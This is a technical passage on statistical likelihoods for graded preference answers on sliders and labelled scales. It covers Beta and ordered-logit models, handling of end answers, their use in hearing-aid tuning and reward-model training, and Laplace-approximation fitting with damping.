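Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen compared the warped, truncated Gaussian and Beta models in 2013, first on simulated data. They drew one smooth function and one periodic function, added noise of each of the three types, and measured how well each model predicted new answers. The model that matched the noise always predicted best. When the noise was of another type, the Beta model came second in all four cases and the truncated Gaussian came last in all four. This makes the Beta model the safest of the three when the noise type is unknown, but the evidence is limited because the test used only two functions and ten draws of noise for each type.

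They then used two sets of real ratings. In HA-I, seven people with hearing loss rated sixteen hearing-aid settings three times each while listening to speech. In HA-II, four people rated fifty settings while listening to speech in noise. Each model learned from one repetition and predicted another. They scored the predictions on two measures, and lower is better for both. The first is the negative log predictive density, which is lower when a model gives higher density to the answers that occurred. The second is the mean squared error of the predicted average.

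| Data | Measure | Warped | Truncated Gaussian | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-I | Negative log density | −66.1 | −96.1 | −101.2 |
| HA-I | Mean squared error | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| HA-II | Negative log density | −7.7 | −9.3 | −14.1 |
| HA-II | Mean squared error | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.035 |

The Beta model described the scatter best in both data sets, but its lead over the truncated Gaussian may be due to chance. For HA-II, the only significant difference in log density was between the Beta and warped models. The paper's note on HA-I contradicts itself, but it probably means that the warped model was significantly worse than the other two, with no significant difference between them.

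The squared errors are less favourable to the Beta model, whose error on HA-II was significantly higher than that of both rivals. The 0.001 on HA-I may be a misprint, because the paper reports that it differs significantly from the Beta model's 0.010 but not from the warped model's 0.013.

These were ratings of single sounds, so the results may not carry over to comparisons. Neither measure shows whether a model would have picked the right setting for the wearer, which depends more on the order of the predictions than on the shape of the scatter.

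### When the answer is exactly 0 or 1

A slider stops at each end, so a wearer who finds u unbearable can push the slider to exactly 1 without aiming for that value. The Beta density at 1 is usually zero or infinite, so one such answer makes the likelihood of the whole session zero or infinite. Kosmidis and Zeileis note that the R package betareg used to stop with an error in this case. The warped model also fails, because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. The truncated Gaussian and the continuous Bernoulli have finite densities at the ends, but both give repeated answers of exactly 1 probability zero.

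Dropping these answers is a bad idea because they are the wearer's strongest statements. The usual remedy is to squeeze all the answers slightly towards the middle. Smithson and Verkuilen proposed replacing y with

(y(n − 1) + 0.5)/n,

where n is the number of answers, and Cribari-Neto and Zeileis call this transformation useful in practice. With twenty answers, a 1 becomes 0.975. The dependence on n is awkward in a session where the program refits after each answer, because the same push to the stop counts as 0.9 after five answers and 0.95 after ten.

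The size of the squeeze can matter a great deal. For example, suppose a wearer compares the same pair five times and answers 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 1. The average is 0.76, which corresponds to Δ = 1 at σ = 1. The table shows the maximum-likelihood fit of the Beta likelihood after replacing only the 1 with a smaller number. The last column repeats the fit with ν held at 10.

| Value used instead of 1 | Fitted μ | Fitted ν | Fitted Δ | Δ with ν = 10 |
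|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 15.9 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.77 | 4.7 | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| 0.999 | 0.79 | 2.9 | 1.13 | 1.49 |
| 0.999999 | 0.82 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 2.11 |

Recording a full preference as 0.999999 instead of 0.99 cuts the fitted precision from 4.7 to 1.6, though no one could see the difference on a slider. This happens because the log-likelihood contains log(1 − y), which falls without limit as y approaches 1. In the first row each answer is worth about seventeen forced choices, and in the last row fewer than three. Fixing ν only moves the distortion into Δ, which more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom. If a large squeeze moves only the end answers, a full preference recorded as 0.9 counts as weaker than an answer of 0.95. Cross-entropy needs no squeeze and gives μ = 0.76.

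Kosmidis and Zeileis found the same sensitivity in real reading scores from 44 children, 13 of whom had the maximum score. They varied the squeeze from a millionth to a tenth and tested whether the effect of IQ on reading differed between children with and without dyslexia. The evidence for a difference ranged from weak to strong, and it was weaker when the transformed scores were closer to the originals.

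### Separate probabilities for the ends

Another solution is to give the ends probabilities of their own. Ospina and Ferrari (2011), in *A general class of zero-or-one inflated beta regression models*, combined a Beta density with a point mass at 0 or at 1. The zero-and-one-inflated version has both:

- y = 0 with probability p₀
- y = 1 with probability p₁
- otherwise, y follows a Beta distribution

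The likelihood of an interior answer is the Beta density multiplied by 1 − p₀ − p₁.

p₀ and p₁ are hard to choose. If they are constants, an answer of exactly 1 has the same probability whatever Δ is, so the wearer's most emphatic answer provides no information about the preference. The usual alternative is to give p₀, p₁ and μ separate regressions, but that triples the number of coefficients and allows absurd results, such as both ends becoming more likely when v improves. Twenty answers are too few to fit three regressions. The model makes more sense when answers at the ends have a different cause from the others, for instance when some people ignore the slider and jump to an end out of habit, and when there are enough data to estimate that behavior.

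Kubinec (2022), in *Ordered Beta Regression*, tied the three parts together with a single hidden scale and two cut points on it. The further the hidden value lies beyond a cut point, the more likely the answer is to be at that end. In a comparison, swapping the options should swap the ends, so the cut points must lie at −k and +k. With the logit link, this gives

P(y = 1) = 1/(1 + exp(k − Δ)) and P(y = 0) = 1/(1 + exp(k + Δ)),

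and the remaining probability goes to a Beta distribution with mean 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). The model has only one parameter more than the ordinary Beta likelihood. With k = 3, two equally good settings produce an answer at each end about 5 percent of the time. At Δ = 1, the chance is 12 percent for the end nearer v and 2 percent for the other, and at Δ = 3 half of all answers are exactly 1.

An answer of 1 is now strong but limited evidence. With k = 3, it favours Δ = +1 over Δ = −1 by 6.6 to 1. If the answer is squeezed instead, it can favour Δ = +1 by almost any amount, depending on how far it is squeezed.

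Kubinec tested several methods on 10,000 simulated data sets of 100 to 4,000 observations each. The table shows how often each method got the sign of an effect wrong, and the typical ratio of the estimated effect to the true effect. Fractional logit is Papke and Wooldridge's cross-entropy method with the logit link.

| Method | Wrong sign | Estimated effect / true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered Beta | 0.6% | 0.99 |
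| Fractional logit | 0.9% | 1.01 |
| Zero-and-one-inflated Beta | 1.6% | 0.98 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 1.7% | 1.02 |
| Beta, end answers dropped | 25.4% | 0.92 |
| Beta, squeezed | 25.6% | 0.66 |

The ordered Beta model ranked first, as expected, since the simulated data came from it. The poor results for squeezing and dropping are more informative, but they probably overstate the harm for a wearer with one end answer in twenty, because the simulation required at least five observations at each end and often produced many more. On real data, a historical index of voting rights in Europe, ordinary linear regression had the best predictive fit, which Kubinec attributes to the large share of answers between the ends. The squeezed Beta model fitted these data badly; with 60,933 observations, the formula had moved the ends by less than a hundred-thousandth.

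In a short session, the wearer may never give an answer at either end of the scale, and the data then do little more than rule out small values of k. Kubinec suggests an informative prior for the cut points in such cases. A hearing clinic could base this prior on data from earlier wearers.

Kosmidis and Zeileis offer a third option that suits sliders well. They let a Beta distribution extend a distance w beyond each end, from −w to 1 + w, and record anything past an end as 0 or 1. An answer of exactly 1 means the wearer would have pushed further if the slider had been longer. Its probability is the area of the extended distribution above 1, so the answer doesn't have to be moved inside the scale by an arbitrary amount. When w is zero, this is the ordinary Beta model. As w grows, it approaches a normal distribution with values past the ends recorded as 0 or 1. They average over w using an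 exponential distribution and estimate its mean from the data. In an investment experiment with 570 participants, this model fitted slightly better than that normal model. betareg has included it since version 3.2-0.

*A New Family of Regression Models for Outcome Data* (2023) uses a single model for the mean to cover the whole interval, including both ends, without rescaling, point masses or cut-offs.

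### Answers at exactly the middle

Sliders often start in the middle, which produces another cluster of identical answers. In *Efficient Individualization of Hearing Aid Processed Sound*, an experiment with graded comparisons, hearing aid wearers reported no preference by leaving the slider where it was. One of the five heard no difference between any of the settings and seldom moved it. The Beta density is finite at 0.5, so the software gives no warning, but a run of untouched sliders looks like very consistent answering and can make the fitted ν far too high for the comparisons in which the wearer did have a preference. Requiring the wearer to touch the slider before continuing would at least distinguish a judgement of "no difference" from a skipped question.

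### Which likelihood suits which data

The ordered Beta model with symmetric cut points is a sensible default for a single wearer who gives a few answers at the ends of the scale. If the wearer never answers at either end, the ordinary Beta likelihood is simpler and works nearly as well.

| Likelihood | Answers of exactly 0 or 1 | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | Fails | Scatter that shrinks towards the ends, with no answers at the stops |
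| Truncated Gaussian | Runs, but does not explain repeated end answers | Scatter of similar size along the whole slider |
| Warped | Fails | Answers well inside the interval, where fast exact updates matter |
| Cross-entropy, weighted by ν + 1 | Handles them directly | Any scatter, when only the average answer matters |
| Continuous Bernoulli | Runs, but does not explain repeated end answers | Very scattered answers with no peak inside the interval |
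| Squeezed Beta | Depends on the size of the squeeze | One or two end answers, if several squeezes give the same result |
| Zero-and-one-inflated Beta | Separate probabilities | Large data sets in which end answers have their own cause |
| Ordered Beta | Probabilities that depend on Δ | End answers that express strong preference, even in small data sets |
| Extended-support Beta | Preferences beyond the end of the slider | Wearers who would have pushed further if they could |

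## Stepped sliders and scales with labelled levels

Few answer scales are continuous. Sliders usually move in small steps, and many studies offer only a few labelled levels, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". An answer on such a scale is a category, so the likelihood must assign each category a probability. Answers at either end of the scale then have positive probability, which the Beta density cannot give them.

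### A slider with steps

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) models a stepped slider that people use to teach a robot. The person watches videos of two ways the robot could serve a drink and moves the slider towards the better one. The slider runs from −1 (full preference for u) to 1 (full preference for v), so a position r corresponds to y = (r + 1)/2 on the scale from 0 to 1.

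Without noise, the answer is proportional to the utility difference until Δ reaches a saturation point D, beyond which the person reports full preference:

r = Δ/D if Δ is between −D and D, r = 1 if Δ is higher, and r = −1 if Δ is lower.

The person then makes a normally distributed error e with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the slider records the mark nearest to r + e. The marks are a distance h apart, and the slider records any value below −1 as −1 and any value above 1 as 1.

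The saturation point is D = αδ, where δ is the largest utility difference between any two available options and α is a personal constant between 0 and 1. If δ = 4, someone with α = 1 reports full preference only when comparing the best option with the worst, and answers 0.35 when Δ = 1.4. Someone with α = 0.5 reaches full preference at Δ = 2 and answers 0.7 to the same question. Doubling every utility doubles both Δ and D, so the answer doesn't depend on the arbitrary unit of utility.

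A low α describes a wearer who tends to jump to the ends of the slider. A wearer who tends to stay near the middle would need an α above 1, which the paper rules out, although the formulas allow it. For example, α would be 2 for a wearer who never moves the slider more than halfway from the middle to either end. Neither the probit nor the logit link can represent this wearer.

The probability of a mark t between the ends is

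P(t) = Φ((t + h/2 − r)/s) − Φ((t − h/2 − r)/s),

and the top mark takes all the remaining probability above 1 − h/2. For example, let v be better by half the saturation difference, so that r = 0.5. Wilde and colleagues used s = 0.35 and h = 0.1, which gives 21 marks. The slider lands on the top mark if the error exceeds 0.45, which has a probability of 1 − Φ(0.45/0.35), or about 10 percent. It lands on the wrong side of the middle if the error is below −0.55, which has a probability of about 6 percent. The correct mark, 0.5, has a probability of only 11 percent, barely more than the top mark, which collects the whole upper tail.

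The model adds the error after saturation. However bad u is, the noiseless answer never exceeds 1, so the slider reaches the top mark at most 56 percent of the time. That is probably too low for a wearer who pushes the slider firmly against its stop. The chance of an answer on the wrong side also never falls below about 1 in 740, which acts like a very small slip rate.

The value of 0.35 comes from a pilot with three people. Wilde and colleagues tried twenty noise levels from 0.05 to 1 and kept the one that best predicted ten further answers from each person. They take the high value as a sign that the model may be inaccurate, and suggest trying non-normal errors. One likely fault is that the model uses a single s for both close and lopsided comparisons, a problem familiar from ordinary regression.

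As h shrinks to zero, the slider becomes continuous. At h = 1 only three marks remain, and the question becomes a choice between u, v and "about equal". The person with r = 0.5 chooses v half the time, "about equal" nearly as often, and u only 0.2 percent of the time. Most of the wrong-side answers on the fine slider were small, so the coarse scale rounds them to a tie.

### From marks back to utilities

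Wilde and colleagues convert each answer into a distribution over the utilities, although one could simply multiply the prior by these probabilities of each answer. For each possible noiseless answer r, they treat all the utilities that could have produced it as equally probable. For example, r = 0.5 requires Δ to be exactly half of D, while r = 1 requires only that Δ is at least D. They then average the resulting distributions over r, weighting each r by its probability given the mark on the slider. The posterior is the product of the prior and the averaged distributions for all the answers.

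Each factor in this product is already a posterior, with a uniform prior built in. For preferences short of saturation, the factor is proportional to

P(mark | r)/g(r),

where g(r) measures how many of the candidate utilities lead to the noiseless answer r. Bayes' theorem calls for the numerator alone. Dividing by g(r) favours utilities that make unusual predictions, and the effect compounds with every answer.

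For example, suppose that four descriptions of a wearer are initially equally probable. Three predict r = 0.2 for some pair, and the fourth predicts r = 0.6. The wearer answers 0.4, which is equally probable under both predictions, so the answer should not change the probabilities. An ordinary likelihood leaves the fourth description at 25 percent. The longer route assigns half of the probability to each prediction and splits the half for r = 0.2 among three descriptions, which raises the fourth to 50 percent. A second answer of 0.4 raises it to 75 percent.

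Taken literally, the average also gives no weight to utilities beyond the saturation point, because r = 1 is a single point in an integral. A program can avoid both problems by using the ordinary probability of each mark, as the paper does in one of its rules for choosing the next question.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) repeats the longer route for sliders, but it multiplies ordinary likelihoods when people wearing a walking exoskeleton label each gait with a category such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the same likelihood for labels in a toolbox for tuning robots. Both works place a Gaussian process prior on the utilities and divide the utility scale into bands, one for each label. The same idea works for comparisons.

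### Thresholds on the utility scale

The slider model assumes that the marks are evenly spaced. Labelled levels may be unevenly spaced. For example, the step from "slightly better" to "better" may be smaller than the step from "better" to "significantly better". A threshold model estimates the spacing from the data. It assumes that the person perceives Δ plus a random error and reports the level whose band contains the result.

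Take a scale with three levels of preference in each direction and "about equal" in the middle. It needs thresholds 0 < c₁ < c₂ < c₃ for v and their mirror images −c₁, −c₂ and −c₃ for u. Let F(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the distribution function of a logistic error. The probabilities are then:

- v significantly better: 1 − F(c₃ − Δ)
- v better: F(c₃ − Δ) − F(c₂ − Δ)
- v slightly better: F(c₂ − Δ) − F(c₁ − Δ)
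- about equal: F(c₁ − Δ) − F(−c₁ − Δ)

Changing the sign of Δ gives the probabilities of the levels for u. Statisticians call this the ordered logit model, or ordered probit if Φ replaces F. With one threshold at zero and no middle level, ordered logit is the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the probabilities for thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3.

| Answer | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
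| v significantly better | 4.7% | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| v better | 13.5% | 25.8% | 31.8% |
| v slightly better | 19.5% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| About equal | 24.5% | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| u slightly better | 19.5% | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| u better | 13.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| u significantly better | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

An answer of "slightly better" favours Δ = +1 over Δ = −1 by 2.3 to 1, which is less than the 2.7 to 1 of a forced choice under the Bradley-Terry model. "Better" favours it by 4.5 to 1 and "significantly better" by 6.6 to 1. An end answer in the ordered Beta model with k = 3 also gives 6.6 to 1, because the two formulas are identical. Raising c₃ makes the top answer rarer and more informative, but the ratio can never exceed e², about 7.4, which limits the effect of one careless answer. With normal errors the ratio has no upper limit. Tucker and colleagues found that the logistic function worked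 better than Φ in their toolbox, and they attribute this to its heavier tails.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, applied ordered logit to reward models, using HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets in which people compared pairs of language-model outputs on a seven-level scale. They fitted the thresholds and the reward model together. To keep the thresholds in order, they fitted the logarithms of the gaps, so that c₁ = exp(a₁), c₂ = c₁ + exp(a₂), and so on. Exponentials are always positive, so each threshold is larger than the one before. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses ordered logit for people who express the strength of a preference as a number of cards. It keeps the thresholds in order by imposing a minimum gap instead.

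Mirror-image thresholds are a modelling choice. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be mirror images if swapping the two options reverses the answer. They also tried learning all six thresholds freely, but the mirror-image version scored higher in 10 of 12 combinations of data set, language model and benchmark.

Thresholds can also account for a person's habits in using the scale. c₃ is high for a wearer who avoids the ends of the scale and low for one who readily uses them. Afsharrad and colleagues learned one set of thresholds for all raters, which captures only the average habit. A hearing clinic would want separate thresholds for each wearer, but three are a lot to learn from twenty answers. Bıyık fixed the thresholds in advance because estimating them can take a lot of computation. This is simpler, but it can't capture a person's habits.

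### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Fitting thresholds and utilities together has no best finite solution if some set of values places every training answer inside its reported band. Multiplying all those utilities and thresholds by the same number above 1 keeps every answer in its band but makes the noise relatively smaller, so every answer becomes more probable and the likelihood keeps rising. With the thresholds above, "slightly better" has a probability of 0.24 at Δ = 1. Doubling Δ and the thresholds raises it to 0.46, and multiplying them by ten instead raises it to 0.99.

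Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss as a penalty. Without the penalty, the thresholds kept growing throughout training. Values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best. Smaller values made training unstable, and values above 10 constrained the thresholds too much. The penalty also kept the rewards in a stable range, although it does not apply to them directly.

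A reward model with billions of parameters can memorise its training data, so a perfect fit is a realistic danger. It is less likely with a wearer whose answers contradict each other, because stretching the scale eventually makes an answer less probable when Δ lies outside that answer's band. If the wearer says "about equal" when Δ = 1, multiplying the utilities and thresholds by ten cuts the probability of that answer from 0.20 to 0.007. A Gaussian process prior with a fixed σ_f also makes large utilities improbable. Even so, the thresholds need a prior of their own in short sessions, as the cut points of the ordered Beta model do.

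### Margins, loss weights and soft labels

Language model developers who use the strength of preference have mostly relied on simpler methods. These start from the Bradley-Terry loss, −log F(Δ), where Δ is now the score of the preferred output minus the score of the rejected one.

- A margin a changes the loss to −log F(Δ − a). Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for Llama 2, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better".
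- A loss weight b changes it to −b·log F(Δ). The developers of HelpSteer2 used weights of 3, 2 and 1.
- A soft label p changes it to −p·log F(Δ) − (1 − p)·log F(−Δ). Apple's developers used soft labels, for which Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values.

The table compares how strongly one answer pushes the two scores apart when Δ is currently 1. Each figure is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed. The last column uses the thresholds from the earlier example.

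| Reported level | Margin | Loss weight | Soft label | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Better | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Slightly better | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Negligibly better | 0.27 | no value | −0.08 | no such level |

Margins and loss weights always push the scores further apart, even when the rater saw only a slight difference. Soft labels push them apart only until the score difference Δ reaches a target, which is 1.10 for a label of 0.75 and 2.94 for a label of 0.95. Ordered logit also has a target for every level except the top one. The target is the middle of the reported band, which is Δ = 1 for "slightly better".

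Afsharrad and colleagues object that these devices lack a model of how people choose a level, and that developers must set the numbers by hand and reset them whenever the scale changes. The first objection holds for margins. If the loss came from a likelihood, exp(−loss) would be the probability of each answer, and its values for the eight possible answers would sum to 1. With Meta's margins, those values sum to 1.87 at Δ = 0 and to 3.14 at Δ = 3.

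The objection is weaker against the other two devices, loss weights and soft labels. Weighting the loss by 3 gives the likelihood of three identical forced choices. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) likewise interprets weighting as sampling the stronger preferences repeatedly. The soft-label loss is cross-entropy with a developer's guess in place of a slider position. It recovers the right choice probabilities if the guesses are right, for example if the developer assigns 95 percent to "significantly better" and people would choose such an output 95 percent of the time.

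### Predicting the level and ranking the options

Ordered logit is clearly better than the other methods at predicting how strong a preference will be. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this on 448 held-out comparisons from HelpSteer2. The other methods do not predict levels, so the researchers froze the reward models trained with them and then fitted thresholds.

| Method | Exact level | Within one level | Within two levels |
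|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weight | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
| Margin | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Soft label | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Ordered logit | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |

Random guessing among seven levels would be exactly right 14 percent of the time, so 29.7 percent is a modest success. The model got 60.2 percent exactly right on its own training data, which suggests considerable overfitting. On validation data from HelpSteer3, it got about 55 percent exactly right and 85 percent within one level. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the other methods, because reward models usually separate the pairs they have trained on more widely than new pairs. Thresholds fitted to the training pairs may therefore be too far apart for new ones.

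Most developers only need a reward model to rank outputs, and the case for ordered logit is weaker for that purpose. The symmetric ordered logit model had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 combinations, and one of the simpler devices had it in 4. A related loss that treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question scored highest in the remaining one. Each result comes from a single random seed, and some of the leads were 0.003 or less. However, a developer could not have known which of the simpler devices to pick, since loss weights scored highest twice and margins and soft labels once each.

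Chittepu and colleagues provide some evidence in favour of margins. They trained a language model of 3 billion parameters directly on comparisons, without a reward model, and set each margin to the difference between the scores that other language models had given the two outputs. Accuracy on new comparisons hardly changed, from 71.2 percent without margins to 71.9 percent with them. The quality of the model's writing improved more. A separate reward model scored its outputs higher than those of the version without margins 61 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a fixed margin of 1 and 54 percent for loss weights. With only 5,000 training comparisons, margins lowered accuracy from 62.8 to 61.3 percent and loss weights raised it to 64.0 percent, but margins again led to better writing. Margins and loss weights can therefore be useful even though they don't model how people answer,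 but the best choice depends on the goal.

Their own proposal uses no levels. An annotator sees two preferences, A over B and C over D, and says which is stronger. If the annotator picks the first, the utility difference between A and B must exceed the one between C and D, so the current estimate of the smaller difference can serve as the margin for the larger. Like a forced choice, such an answer doesn't depend on how the annotator uses a scale. With the language model GPT-4.1 as the annotator, this method beat the version without margins 62 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for margins based on scores. The task may be harder for people than for GPT-4.1, and a hearing-aid wearer would have to remember four sounds at once.

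### How many steps make a scale continuous

A continuous likelihood is a good approximation when the steps are small compared with the scatter in the answers. Rounding to marks spaced h apart adds roughly h²/12 to the variance. The table compares this added variance with the scatter in the answers of a wearer whose precision ν is 10, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Number of marks | Step | Added variance at a mean of 0.5 | Added variance at a mean of 0.9 |
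|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 23% | 64% |
| 7 | 0.17 | 10% | 28% |
| 11 | 0.10 | 4% | 10% |
| 21 | 0.05 | 1% | 3% |

A scale with about twenty marks is fine enough for a continuous likelihood for most wearers. Eleven marks are borderline, and with seven or fewer, ordered logit is safer. More consistent wearers need finer scales. At ν = 30, rounding to 21 marks adds 3 percent when the mean is in the middle of the scale and 7 percent when it is 0.9. Answers on the end marks need the treatment described in the previous section, however many marks there are.

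Ordered logit becomes impractical as the number of marks grows, because a symmetric model of a 21-mark slider has ten thresholds. For scales with roughly eight to twenty marks, a good compromise keeps the Beta distribution and gives each mark the area under the density between its rounding limits. On a 21-mark slider, an answer of 0.75 gets the area from 0.725 to 0.775, and an answer of 1 gets the area above 0.975. This method needs no thresholds and doesn't require squeezing the end answers. However, the Beta likelihood is no more cautious than before, and with ν = 10 and σ = 1, the top mark favours Δ = +1 over Δ = −1 by about 600 million to one.

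The choice of model should depend on how many positions the wearer actually uses, not how many the slider offers. If a wearer only ever stops a 101-position slider at the ends, the middle and the quarter points, the answers have five levels, and an ordered model will describe them better than a continuous one.

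## Fitting the model, learning the noise level and predicting choices

The posterior under a Beta likelihood has no closed form, so a program searches for the most probable utilities, calculates their uncertainty, and estimates the wearer's consistency ν from the same answers. The Beta likelihood has shape parameters α = νΦ(z) and β = ν(1 − Φ(z)), where z = Δ/(√2σ).

### How one answer changes the utilities

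The search needs the slope of the log-likelihood, which shows how far and in which direction each answer moves the utilities. For one answer, the log-likelihood is

log p(y) = log Γ(ν) − log Γ(α) − log Γ(β) + (α − 1)·log y + (β − 1)·log(1 − y).

Raising f(v) slightly raises α at the rate νφ(z)/(√2σ), where φ is the normal density, and lowers β at the same rate, because the two always sum to ν. The derivative of log Γ is the digamma function, ψ. Writing logit y for log(y/(1 − y)), the chain rule gives

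∂ log p/∂f(v) = νφ(z)/(√2σ) · [logit y − ψ(α) + ψ(β)].

The slope for f(u) is the negative of this.

The bracket is the difference between logit y and its average under the Beta distribution, which *On Approximate Inference for Generalized Gaussian Process Models* (2013) shows is ψ(α) − ψ(β). At Δ = 1, σ = 1 and ν = 10, this average is 1.31, the logit of 0.79. An answer above 0.79 therefore raises the estimate of Δ, and an answer below 0.79 lowers it.

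*Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* prints a different formula, but a numerical check supports the one above. For an answer of 0.9 with the same parameters, the log density is 0.9187 at Δ = 0.99 and 0.9577 at Δ = 1.01, a slope of 1.95. The formula above also gives 1.95. The printed formula gives −2.76, because it attaches the plus sign to u instead of v and omits the factor 1/(√2σ). The printed second derivatives lack similar factors. If √2σ were 1, the only error would be the sign of the slope, but the paper's simulations used σ = 1. These are probably misprints, since a program with the wrong sign would move away from the answers and could hardly have learned anything. For the probit model, Chu and Ghahramani give the right signs and factors.

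### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its highest point. It takes three steps:

1. Find the utilities f̂ that maximise log p(answers | f) − ½fᵀK⁻¹f, where f lists the utilities of all the settings the wearer has heard and K is their prior covariance matrix.
2. Compute W, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood at f̂, with the signs reversed.
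3. Use the normal distribution with mean f̂ and covariance (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹.

In the last step, K⁻¹ + W is the curvature of the *negative* log posterior, so its inverse is a covariance. Nielsen's thesis, which reprints the 2011 paper, clarifies this on a corrections page.

Each answer contributes one number to W, its curvature with respect to Δ:

q = (νφ(z)/(√2σ))²·[ψ′(α) + ψ′(β)] + (νzφ(z)/(2σ²))·[logit y − ψ(α) + ψ(β)],

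where ψ′ is the derivative of ψ. In a model of single ratings, each answer depends on one utility and W is diagonal. A comparison depends on two, so its q appears in four places: with a plus sign on the diagonal for u and for v, and with a minus sign where their rows and columns cross. Suppose that a wearer compares settings 1 and 2, with q = 4, and settings 2 and 3, with q = 2. Then W is:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
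|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Setting 2 | −4 | 6 | −2 |
| Setting 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Every row of W sums to zero, because adding a constant to all the utilities leaves the likelihood unchanged. W therefore has no inverse. Chu and Ghahramani's formula for the uncertainty of predictions contains W⁻¹, so a program cannot use it as written. An equivalent form, (I + WK)⁻¹W, avoids inverting W and also works when K is nearly singular, as it is when two settings are almost identical.

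A single answer illustrates the procedure. Let σ = σ_f = 1 and ν = 10, and let the prior treat u and v as independent, so that Δ has a prior standard deviation of 1.41. The wearer answers 0.9. Each step of Newton's method is the slope of the log posterior divided by its curvature. Starting from Δ = 0, the method moves to 1.54, then 1.32, and converges to 1.34. The curvature there is 3.40 from the answer plus 0.50 from the prior, so the approximate posterior for Δ has mean 1.34 and standard deviation 1/√3.90 = 0.51.

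### Why the search needs damping

The search is easy with binary answers because the log posterior under the probit model is concave, as Chu and Ghahramani prove. It curves downwards everywhere and so has a single peak. The Beta likelihood lacks this concavity. The first term of q is always positive, but the second is negative when the answer contradicts the current estimate of Δ, and it can outweigh the first. At Δ = 1, σ = 1 and ν = 10, the second term outweighs the first for any answer below 0.17.

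This can send Newton's method far in the wrong direction. Suppose the search starts at Δ = 1 and the wearer's answer is 0.1, with the same prior as before. By symmetry, the peak is at −1.34. The slope at the starting point is −8.2, so Δ should decrease. But the curvature is −0.18, and dividing the slope by this small negative number moves the search up to about +45.

Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen used damped steps, which add a positive number λ to the curvature. With g for the slopes of the log-likelihood, the damped step is

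f_new = (K⁻¹ + W + λI)⁻¹·[(W + λI)f + g].

Adding 10 to the curvature in the example moves the search from 1 to 0.16, a short step in the right direction. A program can lower λ after each step that improves the posterior and raise it otherwise. Nielsen's corrected formula uses −λI instead of +λI, so it damps only if λ is negative. Subtracting 10 in the example would move the search the wrong way, to 1.81.

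Another safeguard, called Fisher scoring, is to drop the second term of q during the search. The bracket in that term averages to zero over answers drawn from the model, so the first term is the average curvature, which is never negative. In the example, Fisher scoring moves from 1 to −1.24 in a single step. Computing the covariance at the end still requires the full q.

Neither safeguard guarantees that the search finds the highest peak if there are several. Suppose a wearer strongly prefers v to u, w to v, and u to w, answering 0.99 each time. With a high ν and a weak prior, the posterior has one peak where all three settings are tied and three others that each fit two of the answers but not the third. The Laplace approximation describes only the peak that the search reaches. Restarting the search from several random points takes little computation and can reveal other peaks.

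### Learning ν from the answers

So far ν has been a given number. A program can estimate it by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of all the answers averaged over the prior on the utilities. The Laplace approximation gives

log p(answers) ≈ log p(answers | f̂) − ½f̂ᵀK⁻¹f̂ − ½log|I + KW|.

The first term rewards a close fit, the second penalises large utilities, and the third penalises a posterior much narrower than the prior. A very high ν makes the posterior narrow, so it increases the sum of the terms only if the answers agree closely enough. Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen alternate between finding f̂ for the current parameters and adjusting the parameters by gradient ascent. They estimate σ_f and the length-scale of the prior in the same way.

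They also put a prior on ν, because underestimating the noise did more harm than overestimating it in their initial experiments. They call it vital to avoid an underestimate and say that an overestimate still gave good predictions overall, but they report no figures for this comparison. The asymmetry is plausible, because setting ν too high (underestimating the noise) can let one contrary answer outweigh several sound ones, while setting it too low mainly shrinks the utilities towards zero, which often leaves their order unchanged.

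Their prior on ν is a Gamma distribution with shape 1 and inverse scale 0.05, so its density is 0.05·exp(−0.05ν). The density is highest at ν = 0, the noisiest case, and the mean is 20. The prior is only mildly weighted towards noisier values, with a density 2.7 times as high at ν = 10 as at ν = 30.

Suppose that σ and σ_f are still 1 and a wearer compares one pair four times, answering 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows how strongly the prior and these answers together favour ν = 10 over a lower and a higher value.

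| Comparison | Marginal likelihood alone | With the Gamma prior |
|---|---|---|
| ν = 10 against ν = 3 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| ν = 10 against ν = 30 | 3.6 to 1 | 9.8 to 1 |

Four answers provide little information about ν, and the prior mostly makes high values less credible. Twenty answers provide more but still leave a wide margin of error. Even if the program knew every utility exactly and all the comparisons were close, twenty answers from a wearer with ν = 10 would give a standard error of about 3.

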